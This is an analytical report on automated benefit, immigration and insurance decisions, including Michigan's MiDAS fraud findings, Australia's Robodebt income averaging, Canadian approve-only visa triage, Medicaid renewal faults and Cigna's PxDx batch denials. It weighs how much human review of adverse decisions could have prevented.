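Utah's pilots let software approve a request but not refuse one. In the 2010s, benefits agencies in Michigan and Australia instead automated decisions against people. Their systems decided that people had to repay benefits, often with no official examining the case, and the agencies then collected the money. Much of the harm came from one bad rule, which averaged people's wages over weeks when they had earned nothing. Critics often cite both programs as proof that a person should review every adverse decision, but a reviewer told to apply that rule would have reached the same result.

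### How MiDAS worked

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on 1 October 2013. Around the same time, it laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted a contractor that had recommended automation because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they saw as too harsh on claimants.

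The court described the process in detail:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the weeks in which a person had received benefits. If an employer had not given weekly figures, the software divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks.
2. When the records seemed to conflict, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. People had 14 days to answer by post and 10 days online.
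3. If no answer came, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for certain answers, including "I needed the money", even if the person had also denied giving false information.
4. The agency demanded repayment, a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and interest at 1% a month. If the person did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, it could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

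Because MiDAS re-examined claims up to six years old, many questionnaires went to people who had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. The emails telling them to log in did not mention fraud.

Kevin Grifka, one of the people who sued, earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency divided that sum by 13 and decided he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including those when he was out of work. A lawyer for other claimants told Undark that the software also treated the employer's account as correct whenever it differed from the worker's. Under that rule, the warehouse worker whose employer ticked "quit" by mistake could have received a fraud penalty.

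The state made money from these findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. An agency that brings in money this way has a reason to accuse too many people, much as an insurer that keeps what it doesn't pay out has a reason to refuse too many claims.

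### What the 93% covers

The 93% error rate that most accounts give for MiDAS comes from the first batch of cases that the agency re-examined, in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that of 53,633 cases flagged as fraud, the agency had reviewed 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the computer had decided all the cases in that batch by itself. The 93% therefore leaves out some 31,000 other cases, including those that staff had handled.

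The agency finished its review in August 2017. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it gave results for 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

| Who decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

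That makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of all the cases. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-only cases, so 93% overstates the reversal rate even for cases decided by software alone.

People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Its examiners also overturned every fraud finding based on a failure to answer the questionnaire, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, so some of the people they cleared may have lied. The 85% is the share of findings that the agency could not support. That is still damning, because Michigan law allowed a fraud finding only for an intentional misrepresentation. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a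 bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Without the fraud finding, which the agency later withdrew, she would have owed a fifth of the total.

In many of these cases, a wrongful approval preceded the wrongful accusation, sometimes by years. People usually cite MiDAS as a reason to review adverse decisions, but it is also some evidence for checking approvals.

*Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that, by the state auditor's count, only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this does not show that 92% of all findings were wrong. For comparison, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016.

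Estimates differ on how many people MiDAS accused with no human involvement. The law professor Gilman writes that this happened to over 40,000 people, and the agency's table implies that the software alone decided 64% of the cases. But in the federal lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been fully automatic, and the plaintiffs dropped their claim that humans were rarely involved.

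The two sides probably meant different things by "auto-adjudicated". An employee could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in his old answers and opened the investigation. About four hours later, the software closed it with findings of fraud. Another employee later swore that she had decided the case herself.

### Errors in a case and errors in a rule

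The agency reversed findings about half as often in cases that staff handled as in cases that the software decided. Human review may explain part of that gap, but nobody had assigned the cases at random. The agency also reversed all findings based on unanswered questionnaires, which probably raised the software's reversal rate more than the staff's.

The agency's reasons for reversing staff-handled cases are more informative. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that, partway through the review, the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The counts below are calculated from the agency's percentages.

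| Reason for reversal | Share | Cases | What could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,948 | a different rule, or weekly pay records |
| Claimant gave new information when contacted | 15% | 1,031 | contacting the claimant first |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | waiting, or reopening the file |
| No overpayment had occurred | 5% | 344 | a careful reading of the file |
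| Hearing office returned the case | 0.5% | 34 | varied |

A case-level error happens when someone applies a sound rule to wrong or missing facts about one person. A system-wide error lies in the rule, the data or the code, so it recurs in every case that meets the same conditions. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a careful official who followed instructions would still get the wrong answer, as one would with averaging. Excluding the cases the agency reversed for averaging, its reversal rate would have been about 20%.

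Even here, a reversal did not prove that the claimant had told the truth, because the agency reversed these fraud findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage records, and many employers would not. An investigator who had asked for those records before accusing anyone would often have been unable to prove fraud and should have dropped the case. But staff who decided cases could use the same decision trees as the software, and those trees did not require weekly records.

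A reviewer who reread the file could also miss an error in an individual case. The agency sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address in Flint where she probably no longer lived. After a later letter came back undelivered, she gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 an examiner found that she had committed fraud and a manager approved the decision, though neither had evidence that she had ever seen the questions. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

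In November 2015, the federal Labor Department found that Michigan had broken federal law by deciding that claimants had committed fraud without having staff assess their credibility and intent. It objected separately to debts that Michigan's agency had based on estimated wages. The department repeated the requirement for staff assessment to every state in its 2021 guidance.

### How long Michigan took to correct its mistakes

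The agency switched off fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after it started them. Correcting individual cases often took longer. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that he supposedly owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it declared its findings void because he had been eligible all along. Teddy Broe waited almost 16 months for a correction, partly because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used.

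Carmelita Colvin, whose employer had reported that she quit, fared worse than both men. A judge dismissed her case in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation. In the meantime, a sheriff's office had refused to hire her because of the fraud charge and the debt.

By August 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency was refunding $20.8 million. Compensation for the damage took several more years because the state supreme court did not decide until 2022 that people could sue for it. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

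The group was small because claims had to be filed within six months of the first loss. Bauserman sued in September 2015, so only people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015 could join, as the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains. This cutoff excluded some of the system's earliest victims from the settlement.

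### How Robodebt produced a false debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, used averaging on a much larger scale. Centrelink, which pays the country's social security benefits, took people's income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over the fortnights they had supposedly worked. It then compared these averages with the income people had reported while receiving benefits.

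Suppose a casual shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a tax year, A$26,000 in total, and then gets no more shifts. For the remaining 13 fortnights, the worker truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Assume a simplified income test that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 earned in the same fortnight. The tax record shows only the A$26,000 total and a job that lasted all year.

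| For the 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The annual income is correct and the worker told the truth, but the calculation still produces a debt of A$5,850. According to Victoria Legal Aid, Centrelink averaged income over the employment dates in the tax data. If the record had shown the job ending after six months, the software would have calculated the right fortnightly income and found no debt. The method was therefore most dangerous for people with irregular work, who are also among the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

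Centrelink enforced the debt unless the person could disprove it with evidence such as old payslips or bank statements. For example, it averaged Deanna Amato's 2012 income over 26 fortnights, added a 10% penalty and took her tax refund. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the government conceded in November 2019, shortly before the hearing, that all three steps were unlawful.

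In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's, because the Robodebt figures count debts that lacked a proper legal basis, not debts that were too high. Some people did owe money, and the 2026 settlement has a category for those whose debts, when properly recalculated by Centrelink, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered. A random audit using real payslips could have shown how often averaging gave roughly the right amount, but the law did not allow a debt based on averaging alone, even if the amount was close.

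### Warnings that changed nothing

Centrelink already checked benefits against tax data before 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme found that the government automated this process to start as many cases in a week as it usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. The Commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. While the scheme was running, Austaxpolicy argued that an official still formally had to endorse each result, but that in practice income averaging decided the vast majority of cases.

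In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law, which required benefits to depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

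Independent reviewers of individual cases in Australia also found the faulty rule. People could challenge their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging in numerous decisions, but the government did not stop the scheme.

Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this gap. The Commission recommended that Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal problems and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions and that a public body have the power to audit automated systems. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that the reforms made or planned since then do more to protect individual rights than to remove the underlying causes.

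Compensation has also been slow here. A 2021 settlement paid about A$112 million. After the Commission made thousands of new documents public, two former recipients tried to reopen the case. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them are also eligible if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

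About 125,000 people have registered claims over robodebt, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), about 13 years after the scheme started.

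### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Families in the Netherlands suffered severe harm even though officials handled their cases and judges reviewed them. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications an official would examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official received no explanation for a high score.

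The model affected whose file an official opened, but the largest debts came from the rule the official then applied. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and the parent could prove paying only €800 of the remaining €1,000. The parent would have to repay €9,000 because of a €200 shortfall. An official could read every receipt, calculate the shortfall correctly and still send that demand.

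Appealing did not help Dutch parents much either. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, parents faced the same rule at each stage, unlike in Australia, where the tribunal had told the government that its method was wrong. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

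In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the authority over 232 families who had lost their allowance because officials suspected the childcare agency they all used. Case-by-case review that required evidence against each family before stopping its payments would probably have spared many of them, but the reviewing officials would have had no power to soften the all-or-nothing rule.

### How much could case review have prevented?

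These cases are strong evidence against letting software issue adverse decisions alone, particularly when it treats a failure to respond as proof of guilt. Michigan's agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings its software had made without staff. Requiring an official to speak to the claimant first would have prevented many of those findings.

Mandatory review also limits how quickly a bad rule can spread. If the Australian government had kept to its old pace, Robodebt would have reached perhaps a fiftieth as many people in the same time, even if no official had ever questioned averaging. That protection disappears if officials only click to confirm. The cost of review would not necessarily have stopped the scheme, since an average debt of A$4,100 would pay for many hours of an official's time.

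The evidence that case review would have been enough is much weaker. Michigan's agency later reversed 44% of the findings in cases that staff handled. At that rate, if staff had handled all 62,784 cases, there would have been about 16,500 fewer unsupported findings, but about 27,600 would have remained. Even more might have remained, because the cases staff actually received could have been easier to judge.

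All three programs are also known because they failed. A royal commission would not have investigated an agency whose automated refusals were mostly right, so these cases cannot show how often such systems go wrong.

In August 2015, Michigan assigned every fraud decision to trained staff, who were to contact the claimant or the employer if they needed more information. It also stopped using averaged wages to prove fraud because the Labor Department disallowed the practice. By then, the agency had used averaged wages in at least 4,900 of the cases its own staff had handled.

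## How have systems fared that may approve but not refuse?

Michigan and Australia let software decide against people, but other agencies use approve-only automation, which can grant a request but not refuse one. Such a system can't issue a wrongful denial by itself, and Canadian officers who rechecked a sample of automated approvals almost always agreed with them. The weakness of these systems is that people they do not approve may wait longer, and the officer who opens their file may already be suspicious. About half a million people lost coverage under Medicaid, the American health insurance program for people with low incomes, because states ran the automatic checks wrongly.

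### Accident claims in New Zealand

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is a public insurer that covers injuries regardless of fault. Since September 2018 it has used a statistical model to accept claims. The system can accept a claim or refer it to staff, but "cannot decline claims", according to ACC's *Claims approval technical summary*.

ACC's *Claims approval process* says the model uses 12 million anonymized claims from 2010 to 2016 to estimate the probability that ACC would accept a new one. Before automation, staff handled about two million claims a year and approved 96% of them without asking for more information. eHealthNews.nz reports that 60 people did this work. That is roughly 150 claims per person per working day, or about three minutes each, so automation replaced a fairly cursory check.

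ACC can now accept a straightforward claim at once. In an example from ACC's *How we assess claims*, a man who sprains his ankle walking his dog receives a text message accepting his claim and can take the claim number to a physiotherapist. About 90% of claims are this simple, according to eHealthNews.nz. Staff handle the other 10%, including "sensitive claims", which mostly concern sexual abuse.

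Under the automated system, ACC declined just under 2.4% of claims in one year (NZ Doctor's *ACC's automated claims nearing 2 million a year*). That would be about 48,000 of two million claims. If staff handled 200,000 claims and made all the refusals, they refused about 24% of the claims referred to them, ten times the overall rate, and approved the rest.

The model learned from past decisions, including the mistaken ones. If staff used to refuse too many valid claims of some kind, the model will tend to refer similar claims to a person, who can still correct the mistake. But it will approve more invalid claims of the kinds staff used to approve, without anyone reviewing them. Before the launch, a critic named Forster argued that ACC's figures on refusals came from an "inaccurate dataset", the Otago Daily Times reported in *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*.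 ACC lets claimants see the rules and scores behind its initial decision, according to its *Explaining your claim information*.

### Visitor visas in Canada

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began sorting online visitor visa applications from China and India by software in 2018. It added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes the process for the first two countries:

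1. Rules written by visa officers pick out complicated files, such as those suggesting a criminal record, and send them to an officer.
2. Rules derived from past applications sort the remaining files into three tiers.
3. The software finds Tier 1 applicants eligible. A typical one has visited Canada before and has a good travel history. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3.
4. An officer checks whether every applicant is admissible, which depends on matters such as security, crime and health, and makes the final decision.

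An officer therefore still handles every approval, but for Tier 1 applications usually considers only admissibility. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says the officer can also overturn the software's finding on eligibility.

Canada gives software more power over electronic travel authorizations, which most visitors from visa-exempt countries need before they fly. The software approves some applications on its own (IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*). In 2018 the department approved 3,943,626 authorizations and refused 35,371, or 0.9%, according to IRCC's *PACP* (2023), a briefing for Parliament's public accounts committee.

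The visitor visa program had an unusually good check on its approvals. Nalbandian reports that each day the department gave officers 10% of the Tier 1 files to decide from scratch, without telling them that the software had found the applicants eligible. Up to February 2020, the officers reached the same result 99% of the time. California and Washington do not require insurers to audit a random sample of approvals, which would be a similar check.

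But 99% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Tier 1 contains the easiest files and two officers would probably agree on nearly all of them too. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the officer and the software share, such as accepting a forged bank statement. The department can catch some of these errors by tracking whether people it admitted later cause problems, and it adjusts the model if they do.

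The sample also does not measure the opposite error, sending someone to an officer unnecessarily. IRCC acknowledges that this happens often with visitor records, which let people extend a stay. Officers approve most of the applications the software leaves to them.

### The slower queue

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) says that software can cut the time needed to assess eligibility in a simple visa file by 87% (*Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). That helps everyone if managers move the time saved to the harder files, which managers in another Canadian program did not do.

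In April 2021, IRCC introduced a similar tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner was sponsoring them for permanent residence. The tool passed routine applicants on eligibility and left the others to officers. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) compared the two groups:

| | Passed by the tool | Assessed by an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
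| Applications finalized | 67% | 51% |
| Applications left behind | 33% | 49% |

The department had planned to keep processing times roughly equal by moving staff to the harder files. Instead, it quickly finalized the files that passed automatically to meet higher admission targets. It knew the harder files were falling behind but had no plan to narrow the gap. It also did not monitor whether the tool had reduced overall waiting times.

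An example shows why a target counted in files has this effect. Suppose automation cuts the officer's work on a routine file from one hour to fifteen minutes, while a complex file still takes three hours. Before automation, an hour of routine work added three times as much toward the manager's target as an hour of complex work. Afterward, it adds twelve times as much.

The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea passed automatically more often and waited less than average. The Auditor General noted that conditions in some countries may make files harder to assess, so the tool did not necessarily cause the whole difference. The department had not examined how much of the delay came from complexity. Comparing similar Haitian applications from before and after April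 2021 would have helped to separate the tool's effect from the effect of complexity.

These delays are easy to miss in an assessment that covers only wrongful denials. Canada requires agencies to fill in a questionnaire about the likely effects of automated systems. For two tools that handle work permits, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) rated the effects on people's rights, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", mainly because the tools can't refuse anyone. At this risk level, the federal rules require a meaningful explanation with a denial, but this requirement doesn't cover applicants who are still waiting for a decision.

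*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's similar assessment for visitor visas alongside Reddit posts by applicants. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, and another applicant had a job offer that would not stay open. Reddit posters are not a representative sample, and their posts don't show whether the software delayed them. But the examples show how a delay of a few months can harm applicants, which is a reason to send fewer of the likely valid cases to review.

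An approve-only system in immigration needs a deadline for files that go to an officer, like the one California sets for insurers, or at least a separate target for those files. Without either, an agency can reduce its average waiting time while the harder cases wait longer than before.

### Does a referral influence the officer?

An officer who receives a file for full assessment can guess that the software did not approve it. If ACC's staff refuse about 24% of referred claims, compared with 2.4% of all claims, a referral is evidence that a claim may be invalid, but the officer may count this evidence twice. Suppose the software refers a claim because it lacks a medical note, and 24% of claims with that gap fail. An officer who notices the missing note has already accounted for the reason for the referral. If the officer then treats the referral as fresh evidence and triples the odds against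 the claim, the estimated chance that it is invalid rises from 24% to 49%.

IRCC has tried two ways of preventing this. Das and colleagues report that it withholds the sorting rules and the software's analysis from visitor visa officers. Work permit officers see the result in a spreadsheet, but their manual states that the groups provide "no guidance whatsoever" about risk. The department also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

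Hiding the software's result from officers is probably safer than telling them to ignore it, but it works only if they can't infer the result. Canada's blind quality check makes that inference harder by mixing approved files with the rest. Suppose the software approves 60 of every 100 applicants and the department diverts six of those to officers. The officers then assess 46 files in full, 13% of which the software approved. Diverting more approved files would make it harder to infer the result from a referral, but would use up some of the time that automation saved.

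Lawyers suspect that the system's risk flags and tiers influence officers. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed said in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse once the system flags a file as high-risk. She cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, which would leave little time to form an independent view. But she had seen language about risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of files. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* also presumes that knowing an applicant's tier might sway an officer, but does not present this as a finding.

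None of this measures how seeing the software's result affects officers' decisions. The department could test that by showing the result to some officers, hiding it from others, and comparing their decisions on similar files. Experiments on deference to machines, which a later section covers, give reason to expect some difference.

Any such influence could grow over time. IRCC derives some of its rules from earlier decisions, and Das and colleagues report that the visa system's peer reviewers endorsed retraining it every three months. If officers refuse more applicants because the software referred them, the next version will rate similar applicants as poor risks. It will then send more of them to officers who expect to find something wrong, though it still won't refuse any itself.

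Applicants have little means of contesting any of this. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge how the system classified a file, and that the records applicants can obtain do not state outright whether it played a role. A refused applicant can go to the Federal Court, but someone still waiting has no refusal to challenge yet. In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), as Meurrens Law explains, a judge also held that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair.

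### Flags on air passengers

The case for human review of automated flags is strongest when most of the flags are false. Under the European Union's passenger name record directive, governments automatically screen airline booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that officials must individually review every match by non-automated means. The system takes no action against other passengers, so this is in effect adverse-only review.

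The Court of Justice of the EU considered the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* reports that the Court cited a European Commission finding that five out of six people identified by the automated analysis were false matches. At that rate, if the analysis flagged 600 people, a perfect reviewer would clear 500 before the police acted against them. If reviewers instead clear nine in ten false matches, the formula from the discussion of *Mathews* implies that a $50 review is worth its cost when acting on a false match does more than about $67 of harm.

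Even a fairly accurate system can produce a high share of false matches, because the people it looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of every million passengers are real suspects. Software that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.045% of the others will flag about 450 innocent people, so five out of six matches will be false. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thinks the error rate is enough to show that the method is unsuitable. The Court allowed the method, partly because of the human review.

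The judges also required governments to give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for checking a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. People affected must eventually learn enough to decide whether to go to court. Reviewing matches can't reveal how many dangerous passengers the software missed, so the five-in-six figure measures only one kind of error.

The EU plans a similar division of work for ETIAS, a travel authorization that citizens of 59 visa-free countries will need before visiting 30 European countries. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects the system to approve about 97% of applications automatically within minutes and pass the other 3% to officials. These figures are a forecast, because the system had not launched by July 2026, when ETOA (2026), a tourism trade association, was still reporting speculation that the launch would be delayed.

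Under the ETIAS rules, if the software finds a match in a database, the central unit at Frontex checks whether the record concerns the applicant before any full manual assessment. If the match holds or doubts remain about the applicant's identity, the case goes on to manual processing under the regulation's chapter *Creation of the application file and examination of the application*. A national unit then issues or refuses the authorization. The Frontex check should clear a traveler who merely shares a name with someone on a watchlist.

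Human review will help travelers less when they match a profile. Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* explains that the system will also compare applications with "risk indicators", which describe types of people thought to pose a risk. An official can confirm that an applicant fits the description without learning whether that person is dangerous. If the indicators resemble those used for passenger data, most of the resulting referrals may be false, and national officials will need other evidence to identify them.

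### When an unanswered form ends coverage

In New Zealand and Canada, a person has to make the refusal. In Medicaid, people can lose a benefit without anyone deciding that they are ineligible. States must periodically check whether each person still qualifies. They first look at data they already have, such as wage records, and automatically renew coverage if the data confirm eligibility. Otherwise, the state sends the person a form. Failing the data check should therefore not end coverage by itself, but someone who doesn't return the form can still lose it.

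States paused most Medicaid terminations during the pandemic and resumed them in April 2023. On 30 August, the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, warned every state about a fault in the automatic checks. Some systems tested whole families instead of individuals, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS reveals states are incorrectly processing ex parte renewals* (2023) pointed out that this had no basis in regulation.

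Suppose a mother's new wage puts her above the income limit for adults but leaves her daughter well below the higher limit for children. The state's data are enough to renew the daughter's insurance, but a system that checks eligibility for the household as a whole renews neither of them and sends a form. The mother assumes that neither of them still qualifies and throws the form away, and the daughter loses her insurance.

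By 21 September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had acknowledged the fault, and about 500,000 people were due to regain coverage. CMS said a "significant number" were children but had no breakdown, though some accounts describe them all as children (CBS News' *Qualify for Medicaid?*). CMS made the states pause the affected terminations. In a call reported by America's Essential Hospitals, a CMS official said repairing the systems might take several months.

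The 500,000 does not include everyone who lost coverage while still eligible. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS takes swift action to require states to address Medicaid auto-renewal errors* (2023) noted that Texas was missing from the total even though it had already ended coverage for between 500,000 and 750,000 children. Texas had told CMS that it tested each person's eligibility individually, but it was renewing hardly anyone automatically. Individual testing protects few people if the state seldom completes the test. The federal health department had projected that 74% of the children who lost coverage would still be eligible.

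Human review would have stopped the termination only if the caseworker had checked the daughter's eligibility against the state's data. Checking whether the mother had returned the form would have confirmed the termination. The Georgetown center suggested comparing automatic renewal rates for children and adults, which could also have exposed the fault without anyone opening a file. Children are more likely than adults to remain eligible, so if the rates are the same, the state is probably making a mistake.

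States will soon use such checks for the harder question of whether people meet a work requirement. Public Law 119-21, the federal budget law of July 2025, requires many adults under 65 to show 80 hours a month of work or another approved activity to keep Medicaid, starting by 1 January 2027. States must first try to confirm this from payroll and other data without asking the person for anything. If they can't, they must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply before ending coverage. The data check can again approve but not refuse, though people it can't confirm can lose coverage if they don't reply.

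Wage records will settle fewer of these cases than they do for income. They omit many self-employed people and usually give quarterly totals, although the requirement is monthly. The law accepts monthly earnings of $580, the federal minimum wage for 80 hours, in place of a record of hours. Someone who earned $1,200 in March and nothing in January or February would pass for March, but their quarterly average is $400 a month. The state will repeat Michigan's mistake if it treats that average as proof that the worker fell short. If it uses the average only to approve people, the worker will get a form and can send a pay slip.

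## What has human sign-off on denials achieved in health insurance?

Adverse-only review in health insurance predates the recent laws on AI. Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. Federal rules impose a similar duty on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of people in Medicare. For a time, these reviews cost enough to discourage insurers from refusing small claims. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, then found a way for its doctors to sign refusals in about a second each.

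### Where the clinician signs

Insurers judge medical need at two points: before treatment, through prior authorization, and afterward, when the bill arrives. A prior authorization request usually goes through these steps:

1. The doctor's office sends the request and supporting records, often through an online portal.
2. Software compares them with the insurer's criteria and may approve the request at once.
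3. A nurse screens the remaining requests.
4. A medical director, meaning a physician who works for the insurer, decides the doubtful cases and signs any refusal on medical grounds.
5. The patient or doctor can appeal to the insurer and often, after that, to an outside reviewer.

Bills follow a similar path, except that software can reject a wrongly coded bill without a doctor's involvement. Refusing a bill leaves the patient owing money, while refusing prior authorization may mean the patient never gets the treatment.

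In a survey by state insurance regulators, 84% of commercial insurers said they used AI tools, according to a KFF Health News story carried by Local News Matters (2026). Insurers have consistently said that they don't use AI to deny prior authorization. If so, they already automate only approvals, and how much this helps patients depends on what the medical director does before signing a denial.

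### Cigna's one-second reviews

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one, who estimated that fifty claims took ten seconds.

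Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending six minutes on each claim would have taken 30,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 90 doctors over the same period. One medical director signed 121,000 refusals in those two months.

The history of PxDx is good evidence that real review had deterred Cigna from refusing small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, said it solved this problem. In 2014, Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without review. It estimated that adding the test to PxDx's list would produce over 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That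 is roughly $135 per refusal, less than review by a nurse and a doctor would have cost, so Cigna could save money only if nobody read the files.

The error-cost calculation predicted that an insurer would behave this way once a signature cost it almost nothing. Appeals did little to discourage it, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. If it refused 100 valid claims of $200 each and all five people who appealed won, Cigna, or the employer whose plan it administers, would still keep $19,000 that it owed.

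Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment and so never denied anyone care. Muney argued that the list stopped payment for unnecessary or harmful tests that Cigna was entitled to refuse. Some of the 300,000 refusals must have been correct, and it is also wasteful to pay every small claim because checking it costs too much.

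But a list can't account for a patient's circumstances. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have documented one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had looked at the records, so this patient needed better judgment as well as a longer review.

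Nobody has published an error rate for PxDx. ProPublica reported that a member of Congress had written to Cigna suggesting that PxDx was making people pay for covered care, citing a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorization denials. That rate is a weak basis for estimating PxDx's error rate, since PxDx handled small bills after treatment, which people have less reason to contest.

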